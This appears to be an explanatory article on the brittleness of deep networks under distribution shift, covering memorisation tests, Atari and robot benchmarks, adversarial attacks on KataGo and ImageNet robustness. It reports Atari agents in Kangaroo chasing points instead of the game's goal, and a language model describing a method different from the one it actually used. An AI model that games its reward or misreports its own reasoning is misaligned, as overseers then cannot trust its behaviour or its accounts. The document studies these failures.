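# Brittleness of deep networks under small changes, and the limits of memorisation in open-ended domains

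## What counts as memorising, and what counts as a small change?

A machine learning system is brittle if it works well in familiar conditions but tends to fail when some detail of those conditions changes. People use the word most often about deep neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation, many robots, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A network that recognises street scenes well in summer may make mistakes when there is snow on the ground, although people easily recognise the same streets.

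The obvious remedy is to train on more cases, including snow. This can work completely in a closed domain such as noughts and crosses, which has so few positions that a program can store the best move for each one. Language, natural scenes and the physical world are open-ended domains, where nobody can list every possible situation in advance and new combinations keep appearing. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery illustrated the difficulty with Roomba robot vacuum cleaners, which kept driving through dog mess and smearing it around the house. The makers gathered a large and varied set of pictures of dog mess. One owner replied that he wished they had done the same for rugs, because his machine mistook black stripes for cliffs and cleaned one small square over and over.

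Much depends on whether a network has stored its training examples or learned something that applies to other cases. People often argue about this, and Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, attributes some of the confusion to a lack of shared terms.

### From examples to a network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a network might sort small pictures into "cat" and "not a cat". If each picture is 28 by 28 pixels, the input is a list of 784 brightness values. The first layer computes weighted totals of these values and applies a simple nonlinear function to each total, most often max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each later layer does the same to the results of the layer before it, and the last one outputs a probability that the picture shows a cat. In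 symbols, layer j computes $x_j = \sigma(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j)$, where $x_{j-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $W_j$ and $b_j$ hold the parameters, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function.

The network's parameters start out random, and so do its outputs. Training goes through labelled examples, measures how far each output is from the right label (the loss), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After enough rounds, the outputs match the labels. Nobody specifies features such as ears or whiskers, and any parameter setting that gives a low loss is acceptable.

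The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and their activity is the network's representation of the input. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) defines it as the list of activations of all the hidden neurons. A representation usually compresses the input, keeping some information and discarding the rest. The bend discards some of it, since if two pictures differ only in totals below zero, every later layer receives the same values for both. Training discards more. The cat detector's loss depends on a single yes or no, so the network can discard anything in the 784 values that is irrelevant to that answer without increasing the loss. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the training of language models as lossy compression that retains only the information relevant to the training objective.

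Discarding information is mostly good. An encoding that keeps everything typically leads to rote learning, according to *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025). But information counts as relevant here only if it is relevant to the training examples. If a detail never varied in them, nothing in training pushed the network to handle it sensibly.

### Why the usual test says little

Developers normally test a network on examples they held back from training. These come from the training distribution, which is the range of cases that supplied the training examples, together with how often each kind of case occurs. A high score shows some generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on cases outside the training data, but only for cases from the same distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases a model is used on. The inputs can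 change, as when a vision model trained on daytime pictures has to operate at night. The right label can also change while the inputs stay the same, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls a concept shift. The usual test assumes that neither kind of shift occurs, an assumption that Beery calls "never true in the real world".

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On held-back photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average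 fell to 19.7%, and the copies varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The same team found this in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two networks, again identical except for the seed, gave similarly calibrated probabilities for images from the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different ones for images from a fifth. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Many different networks fit the training distribution equally well, so testing on that distribution gives no basis for choosing between them.

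### A table and a rule

Two systems can give the same answers on all their training data and still differ on new inputs, as an example from addition shows. There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, so there are 8,100 ordered pairs to add. Suppose two systems train on half of these pairs. One stores each pair with its sum in a lookup table. The other adds the last digits, carries if necessary, and adds the tens. Both get all 4,050 training sums right. The second system also gets the remaining 4,050 right, but the first has no entries for them and can only guess.

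The table is an extreme case of memorisation, which means storing information about particular training examples that does not help with other cases. Freeborn makes the contrast exact by counting bits. Let $L(H)$ be the length of a hypothesis when written out as briefly as possible, $L(D \mid H)$ the length of whatever one must add to recover the data from it, and $L(D)$ the length of the bare list of data. A hypothesis compresses the data only if

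$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

In the addition example, the answers range from 20 to 198, so there are 179 possible answers and each takes about 7.5 bits to store. A table of the 4,050 training answers therefore takes roughly 30,000 bits. A short program for column addition takes far fewer and leaves no exceptions to list. Each new sum lengthens the table but not the program. Freeborn treats memorisation as the limiting case, with no compression at all. He adds that compression is not enough by itself, since a network can also compress its data by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right.

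Real networks mostly fall somewhere between the table and the rule. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the total, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. This is neither a lookup in a giant table of sums nor the method taught at school. The last-digit path does use a stored table, but a tiny one, with entries such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5", much like the one-digit sums people learn by heart at school.

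Memorising and generalising can also coexist in one network without helping each other. Clear evidence comes from clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round, so that on a five-hour clock 1 + 4 gives 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a memoriser and the true rule can both have zero loss on three training sums from such a clock, yet give different answers on the other 22 of the 25 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of small networks that had learned clock addition and found that they added by rotating around a circle. The networks memorised first, then gradually developed the rotation method while still holding the memorised answers, which they lost only afterwards.

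Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, took this much further. They used a clock with 113 hours and trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums. In the harshest version, they replaced 80% of the training answers, about 5,100, with random wrong ones. Networks that were large enough learned the wrong answers and did much worse on fresh sums. But rotation leaves a wave-like pattern in a network's parameters. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron and deleted the rest, the network answered fresh sums almost perfectly. The deleted part had held most of the wrong answers. The original network had learned the rule, even though its outputs suggested that it had only memorised.

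Memorising is necessary where no rule gives the answer, as with the capital of France or the past tense of "go". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) treats learning rules and memorising facts as joint goals. In its mathematical model, some training labels follow a rule and the rest are random, and a learner has to apply the rule to new cases and also recall the random labels. Spare capacity to store information makes it possible to do both. Simple learners with fixed representations often have to do worse at one task to do better at the other, but in an experiment with images, deeper networks that learned their own representations largely avoided this trade-off.

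### Three ways for a change to be small

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, task or environment, made to test a model. Reports of brittleness nearly always call the perturbation "small", which can mean at least three things.

A small change can mean one that alters the input very little, measured, for example, by the largest change to any pixel in a picture or the number of words edited in a text. Beery shows a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise makes the classifier give a completely different label, perhaps with even higher confidence, though the two pictures look identical to a person.

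A small change can mean one that leaves the right answer the same or changes it in an obvious way. A picture of a pig with added noise still shows a pig, and changing 36 + 59 to 36 + 58 lowers the answer by one.

A change can also count as small if people do just as well after it as before. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, gives the example of a lion on a city block. People recognise it at once, but some popular classifiers get it wrong.

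The pig passes all three tests, which is part of why researchers find such cases so striking. The lion passes only two, because almost every background pixel differs from those in an ordinary photograph of a lion on grassland, making the change large by distance. In arithmetic, a change that is small by distance can still make a problem harder. Changing 36 + 53 to 36 + 59 replaces only one character and raises the answer by an obvious six, but the new sum needs a carry, unlike the old one, so people will be slower and make more mistakes. For a word problem in mathematics, the choice of test can even reverse which of two edits is smaller. Changing one number is a smaller edit than rewording the whole problem if we count the words changed, but a larger one if we judge by whether the answer stays the same.

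The comparison with people is probably closest to what most readers mean by "brittle". It also takes the most work, because someone has to test people on the altered version too.

### Reading a perturbation test

If a model correctly answers 36 + 59, changing the question can help show whether it recalled the answer or worked it out. If the question is put in quite different words, a system that recalls should fail because the wording no longer matches what it stored, while a system that applies the rule should still give 95. If the wording stays the same but 59 becomes 58, the system that recalls should still give 95, while the one that applies the rule should give 94. These tests are better evidence than the model's own account. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, but tracing its computation had revealed a different method.

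Answering 95 after the edit is more informative than an ordinary mistake. Accuracy can drop for many reasons, but a model that keeps giving the answer to the original question is either recalling that answer or failing to take the edit into account.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested both kinds of edit, changing a number and rewording, on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Their main models were three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, small by late-2026 standards. They kept only the problems that a model could solve without writing out any reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, because the model might be recalling those answers. Without written reasoning, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems after a change to one number, and it solved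 81% of the reworded ones. When it could write out its reasoning, the figures were 20% and 99%.

That looks like some recall and a good deal of working out. The recall figures are also somewhat high, because about a tenth of the edited problems had the same answer as before, and a single match in ten attempts counted as recall.

Recall in a network is less rigid than lookup in a printed table. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval that typically succeeds only under small changes of wording. A model that copes with a swapped word or two may well still be relying on memorisation, so a thorough rewording is a stronger test.

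The opposite mistake is to attribute every drop in accuracy to recall. Changing the numbers in a problem can make the arithmetic harder by adding a carry, a fraction or an extra digit, and a model that uses the right method but occasionally slips will then make more errors. Comparing accuracy on the edited problems with accuracy on new problems of equal difficulty would detect this effect.

Rewriting can also make a question ambiguous, drop a condition that the answer depends on, or make the question easier. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to rewrite 100 exam questions without changing the knowledge they required. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, whereas reliance on familiar wording would have lowered it. With so few questions, some of that rise is probably chance, but it suggests that a rewritten question is not always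 equivalent to the original.

Formatting is the hardest of these causes to interpret. A model may lose marks because the layout is unfamiliar, or because it writes "ninety-five" where the scoring program accepts only digits, and neither is an error in addition. Yet *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added harmless openings to mathematics problems, such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together", and found that models which had over-memorised their training problems were less robust to these additions than normal models. Sensitivity to format can therefore be a sign of memorising, or it can be unrelated. One way to tell is to compare the model with one that never trained on the problems.

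## What happens when a game player or robot meets a slightly changed scene?

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a program that plays a game or controls a robot has to keep acting, and each action affects the input it receives next. Researchers call its rule for choosing actions a policy. Here the policy is a trained network that takes an observation, such as the last few frames of a video game, and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action.

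In reinforcement learning, the network begins by acting almost at random. The game returns rewards, usually points, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected total, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This total does not depend on which part of the screen the network used to earn its points.

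Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of points. Someone steers a robot arm with a hand controller while a computer records what the cameras see and how the arm moves. Training then makes the network more likely to produce the recorded movement when it receives the matching view, just as the cat detector learned to produce the right label. Most demonstrations show only smooth successes, so once the arm drifts off the usual path, the network soon receives views unlike any in its training.

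In 2017, Kansky, Silver and colleagues, in *Schema Networks*, trained a standard reinforcement learner on Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The learner did much worse when they changed the game slightly, for instance by raising the paddle a few pixels or adding a wall in the middle of the screen. Their own system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another and used them to plan, coped far better. But it had the advantage of being given the objects, while the standard learner had to work from the pixels. A year later, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested DQN, the first deep network to learn many Atari games from the screen alone, on the alternative modes built into some of those games. It did poorly on modes it had not trained on.

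### Atari games made easier

A lower score on an altered game tells us little if the altered game is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore mostly made the games easier. Removing dangers should not lower the score of a player that has learned the game as people understand it.

HackAtari is a collection of more than 200 variations of Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari alters the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, the player walks a chicken across a motorway, and a collision with a car sends it back. The StoppedCars variation parks every car, which makes crossing trivial. ShiftedShields moves the protective shields in Space Invaders one or three pixels to the right, a change that people often fail to notice.

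The clearest case is Pong, a table tennis game in which each side moves a paddle up and down. The computer opponent always moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, so the paddle's height closely tracks the ball's. A policy can therefore work out where to go from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and both methods earn the same points in training. Maps of which pixels matter most to the network do not show which method it uses, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

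To separate the ball and the opponent as cues, Blüml and colleagues found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is heading for the agent. While the value is positive, their LazyEnemy variation keeps overwriting the opponent's height with its previous value, so the opponent stands still when the agent has to get into position. The ball stays visible and moves by the same rules, so a player who watches the ball can play as well as before. But agents do worse when the opponent's behaviour changes or the opponent disappears from the screen.

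This makes the opponent's paddle a shortcut. Agents that receive the objects' positions instead of pixels also learn to rely on the opponent. The unfamiliar picture of a high ball beside a low opponent may disturb the network in some other way too, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

For the main comparison, the team tested agents that had trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at sixty frames a second. With no further training, the agents played 17 games and 30 variations (32 according to the count beside the paper's chart). Each agent played 30 episodes per game. The scores exclude the points an agent would get by pressing buttons at random.

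Every type of agent did markedly worse on the altered games, and the design of the network mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. DQN, PPO and the other agents that work from pixels with a simpler network lost more than IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate one. IMPALA still averaged above expert human level on the altered games, but in a closer comparison it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, so it must have scored well above human level on the originals.

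Object-centric agents first extract a list of objects with their positions, colours and sizes. Changing colours barely affected them. The best of them, SCoBots, choose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the objects. SCoBots' performance fell by about 20% overall, the smallest drop of any type of agent, and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But most object-centric agents also did badly when a game's rules or movements changed, since a policy can still rely on the wrong object in the list.

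To test whether the variations really were easier for people, the team recruited 128 participants online (another passage gives 134), aged 18 to 73. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes, then played a variation for 15 minutes. Scores rose sharply on eleven games and noticeably on two more. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that never stop chasing, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze, though even there people's scores fell much less than the agents' did.

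The comparison somewhat favours people. They always played the variation last, so some of their gain may come from practice, and they could learn during those 15 minutes while the agents' parameters stayed frozen. The researchers also picked these 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and people were expected not to. The study therefore shows that such failures exist in many games and are not due to difficulty, but it does not measure how often a randomly chosen simplification would cause one.

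A policy can also score low without misreading the screen. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her, and she earns points both for punching the monkeys and for reaching the joey. The agents tend to prioritise punching, so they lose those points in the NoDanger variation, which removes the monkeys. They had learned to pursue points rather than the game's goal of reaching the joey.

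These failures are unlikely to come from a quirk of the old console. In *JAXtari*, a follow-up from the same group, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that they run much faster and are easy to modify. They trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, on 15 of the rewritten games and tested it on altered versions. Its scores mostly fell again, and in games such as Kangaroo it learned the same shortcuts as in the originals. These small networks were each trained on only one game, so the results may not carry over to large models with broad training.

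### Robot arms and moved objects

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, have had broader training. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large numbers of pictures and texts, then train it to imitate demonstrations. The most common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove or a bottle in a basket. By 2025, leading models were succeeding in more than 90% of attempts.

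Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, set out to find what those scores meant. They define a task as $\mathcal{T} = (l, e, G)$, where $l$ is the instruction, $e$ is the environment, and $G$ is a check that returns 1 if the robot has done the job and 0 otherwise. The environment has three parts, $e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0)$: the visual surroundings, the objects, and the objects' starting positions. At each step $t$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ receives the camera view and the instruction and picks a movement, which changes the state of the scene, $s_t$. Its score is the probability of success at some point within a time limit $H$:

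$$J(\pi_\theta; \mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{P}\left[\exists\, t \in \{0, \dots, H\} : G(s_t, l) = 1\right].$$

In these terms, a LIBERO test task has the same $l$, $\mathcal{W}$, $\mathcal{O}$ and $G$ as a training task. Only $R_0$ differs, by shifts too small to notice. *APT* (2026) likewise calls LIBERO an "in-distribution evaluation rather than a generalization benchmark".

LIBERO-PRO changes one part at a time. It can alter an object's colour, texture or size, reword the instruction, change the background and lighting, rearrange the objects, or change the task itself. According to APT, the rearrangement swaps objects' positions while the instruction stays the same, and the new task's instruction names a different object already in the scene.

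Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open model, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, pi0 and the newer pi0.5. The tests covered ten tasks in each of LIBERO's four suites, with 50 attempts per task. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average success rate across the four suites.

| What changed | OpenVLA | pi0 | pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
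| Look of the objects | 81–98% | 79–95% | 92–98% |
| Wording of the instruction | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| Background and lighting | 0–98% | 27–60% | 46–73% |
| Positions of the objects | 0% | about 0% | 8–38% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

Chance does not explain the zeros, because a suite has 500 attempts per perturbation and a policy that succeeded even 1% of the time would very probably have succeeded at least once. The team also moved the target progressively farther from its usual place. OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely once it had moved more than 0.2 units, and the arm headed for the old location. Pi0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

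The 38% for pi0.5 is its average on the LIBERO-Goal suite, where it succeeded in 88% to 98% of attempts on four of the ten tasks and in none on the other six. Its results on the other suites were similarly uneven. After the rearrangement, for example, it always put the barbecue sauce in the basket but never the milk. The model seems to lack a general ability to find objects. Either it can locate only certain ones, or its usual movement happened to still work after some of the rearrangements.

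The high scores in the table need to be interpreted as carefully as the zeros. A model that scores well on reworded instructions might understand them, or it might ignore them, in which case rewording would make no difference. To find out, Zhou and colleagues took the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" and replaced the sentence with "xxx". The robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, it picked up the soup, and when they left the spot empty, it closed its gripper on air.

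Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorised movements and layouts. That seems right for the salad dressing, but that task comes from LIBERO-Object, where each task has its own set of objects, so a model can identify the task from the scene alone. LIBERO-Goal, as *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) explains, keeps the objects and layout fixed and varies only the goal. A policy that ignored the instruction would do the same thing every time there and succeed on roughly one task in ten. All three models scored above 90%, even with reworded instructions, so they must have been using the words at least to choose among the tasks they had practised.

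The models could not use the words in new ways. For example, one model could place a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on when told to, but it consistently failed when asked to do one and then the other.

Zhou and colleagues tested the developers' official LIBERO versions of these networks, which had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on the tasks in the test. OpenVLA had a separate version for each suite. In the training demonstrations the milk was always in nearly the same place, so going to that place worked as well as looking for the milk. The zero scores show the result of this narrow fine-tuning. They don't show whether the same models would find the milk after seeing it in many places.

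For *LIBERO-X* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene had six different tasks on average, so the scene alone no longer identified the task. They retrained five models on the demonstrations and tested them at five levels, each adding a change to the ones before. Pi0.5 did best at every level. It succeeded in 65.2% of attempts when objects were moved slightly and 53.2% when they were moved further. Its success rate fell to 36.0% when the scene was also rearranged, for instance by swapping the target with another object. It fell to 24.1% when new colours, textures and objects were added, and to 18.0% when the instructions were also reworded.

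Varied training probably helps with rearranged scenes. At that level of LIBERO-X, pi0.5 kept more than half of its initial success rate, whereas on LIBERO-PRO it lost more than half in every suite. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and LIBERO-X sets a time limit of 1.1 times the average human time. Rearrangement still caused the largest single drop, an average of 12.7 percentage points across the five models. When a task involved an object that had not appeared in training, pi0.5 succeeded only 7.2% of the time.

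Wang and colleagues also argue that variety in training demonstrations matters more than quantity. They trained one copy of another model, OpenVLA-OFT, on their own demonstrations and a second copy on more than 20,000 from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that reuses the original LIBERO movements. At the easiest level, the first copy succeeded 29.0% of the time and the second 0.9%. But that level closely resembles Wang and colleagues' own training scenes, which only the first copy was trained on, so the gap is due partly to variety and partly to which tasks each copy had practised.

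*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, another 2026 benchmark, which tests new combinations of familiar positions separately from new combinations of familiar tasks. The paper reports that pi0.5 was again the best model, with 64.0% on the spatial combinations and 21.2% on the task combinations. This fits the earlier results. The best model can often do a familiar task in a new arrangement, but it is much worse when it has to combine familiar tasks into a new one.

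Some failures can be corrected with a small adjustment to the model. Moving the camera also badly hurts these models' performance, and *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* traces this mainly to how they represent space, while their knowledge of how to move is largely intact. Adjusting only about 4,000 parameters that rescale the visual representation raised success from new camera angles on LIBERO from 48.5% to 87.1%. Such a small change could not have taught a network with billions of parameters the tasks from scratch, so it must already have had the skill. A score near zero after a change can therefore mean that the policy never learned the skill, or that the new view prevents it from using a skill it has.

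### Losing at Go to a bad player

Go is a good test of whether weak training explains these failures, because the best programs have played enormous numbers of games against themselves and are much stronger than people. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a search through possible continuations with a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query about any position, and it learned only from its own moves. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but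 it did not become good at Go, and human amateurs beat it.

The attacker's main trick, called the cyclic attack, is to build a group of stones and let KataGo surround it, then surround the ring that KataGo's stones have formed. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but keeps rating them as safe until it is too late. *Adversarial policies in Go* illustrates the attack with recorded games. Strong human players can learn it and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

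Every move in such a game is legal under the normal rules. The change is large if measured by how far the positions are from those in KataGo's games against itself, but small by human standards, since players can easily explain to a novice how to defend.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of fixing a weakness in KataGo that people can describe in a sentence, and trained new attackers against each improved version. They measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move, and put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

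KataGo's developer had already tried to fix this weakness by starting some of its practice games from positions with these rings on the board, at first 0.08% of games in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. These networks defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that made a larger, longer ring, and it won 56% of games against a May 2024 network, even with 65,536 visits per move. Another attacker, trained against a December 2023 network, used no ring. Instead, it got KataGo to pointlessly give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo had used.

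The team then alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against the attacker, for nine rounds. Each time, KataGo soon learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So the repeated training gave KataGo some protection, mainly when it had time to search.

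The attackers in all nine rounds used rings. They varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a person defending against them, but KataGo seems to have needed separate training for each variation. This illustrates the problem with adding more training examples. The examples were plentiful and relevant, but what the network learned from them did not extend to the next ring.

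KataGo's weakness might have come from its convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An adapted cyclic attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and the original attack won 2.5% at 512 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on convolution, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions, but they did not test this explanation directly.

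The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. The match provides little evidence about rings. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points at the start, and KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move. Shin won the second game through ordinary good play, simplifying the opening and protecting his lead.

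A month later Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke as saying that researchers first found the method with very weak programs and that people then learned to copy it. His remark sounds like a description of the attacks above, but it isn't experimental evidence. It is unknown whether a freshly trained attacker would still beat KataGo's current networks.

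### A pickup truck under tow

Driverless cars, like Go programs, can fail in unusual situations. In a statement about its February 2024 software recall, the robotaxi company Waymo described two collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

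Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated the software across its fleet over the following weeks. Waymo said the software misjudged the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in persistently different directions. Its statement does not give enough detail to tell whether a learned shortcut was to blame. The second collision is easier to explain. Both cars ran the same software, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the other.

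## How much do image classifiers depend on familiar conditions?

Researchers can test an image classifier by altering one property of photographs and counting the extra mistakes. They have mostly done this with classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs for training and 50,000 for testing, sorted into 1,000 categories such as "tabby cat" and "school bus".

The changes fall into four kinds: damage such as blur, new ordinary photographs, objects in odd places or at odd angles, and noise computed to cause a mistake. Classifiers have improved a great deal on the first three, but much less on computed noise.

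### Blur, new photographs and odd angles

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test photographs damaged in fifteen ways, including blur, grain, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. The image classifier ResNet-50 gets about 76% of the clean photographs right but only about 39% of the damaged ones.

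The usual score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. For a type of damage $c$ at strengths $s = 1, \dots, 5$, with error rates $E_{s,c}$, it is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

averaged over the fifteen types. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, which looks like progress, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean photographs. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the damage had added, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Classifiers had become more accurate without becoming less sensitive to damage.

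DINOv2, a more recent network that Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, gets roughly 22% of damaged photographs wrong, against about 60% for ResNet-50. The 22% is calculated from its score of 28.2% on the usual measure of error on such photographs.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new, unaltered test photographs, now called ImageNetV2, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. On these photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 63.3%, and most other classifiers lost 11 to 14 points.

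The new photographs were probably harder, which explains the drop better than the idea that years of competition had favoured classifiers that happened to suit the old test set. That would have changed the classifiers' ranking, which hardly moved. Online workers had checked whether each picture showed its category, and when Recht and colleagues used only the pictures with the most agreement, the drop disappeared. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that random variation in the workers' answers had made the two sets look better matched than they were. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence of brittleness than the full drop suggests. The gap has also narrowed. CoCa, an image-text model that Yu, Wang and colleagues introduced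 in 2022, scored 86.3% on the old photographs and 80.7% on the new ones.

Unusual settings caused much larger drops in accuracy. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home in assigned rooms and positions, such as a chair lying on its back. Classifiers' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Background matters even when the object looks normal. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other categories. When they chose the worst background for each object, a classifier failed on up to 87.5% of the objects it had otherwise recognised.

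CoCa scored 82.7% on ObjectNet, so the best classifiers can now recognise most objects amid household clutter. Unusual poses remained difficult for longer. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that people excelled at the task, while six leading vision networks, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 were brittle, but Gemini 1.5 did very well. All three general models are now several generations old, and Gemini's result suggests that the problem was never a fixed limit of deep networks. People's accuracy fell to the networks' level when they saw each picture only briefly.

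### A cat with elephant skin

A classifier can rely on the background or an object's surface instead of its shape. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested VGG-19, a standard classifier of the time, on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's first answer matched the shape for only five. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among its possible answers.

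Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues published the best-known version of this experiment the same year, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a cat with an elephant's cracked grey skin and a bear made of aluminium cans. The researchers ignored answers that matched neither object and calculated

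$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

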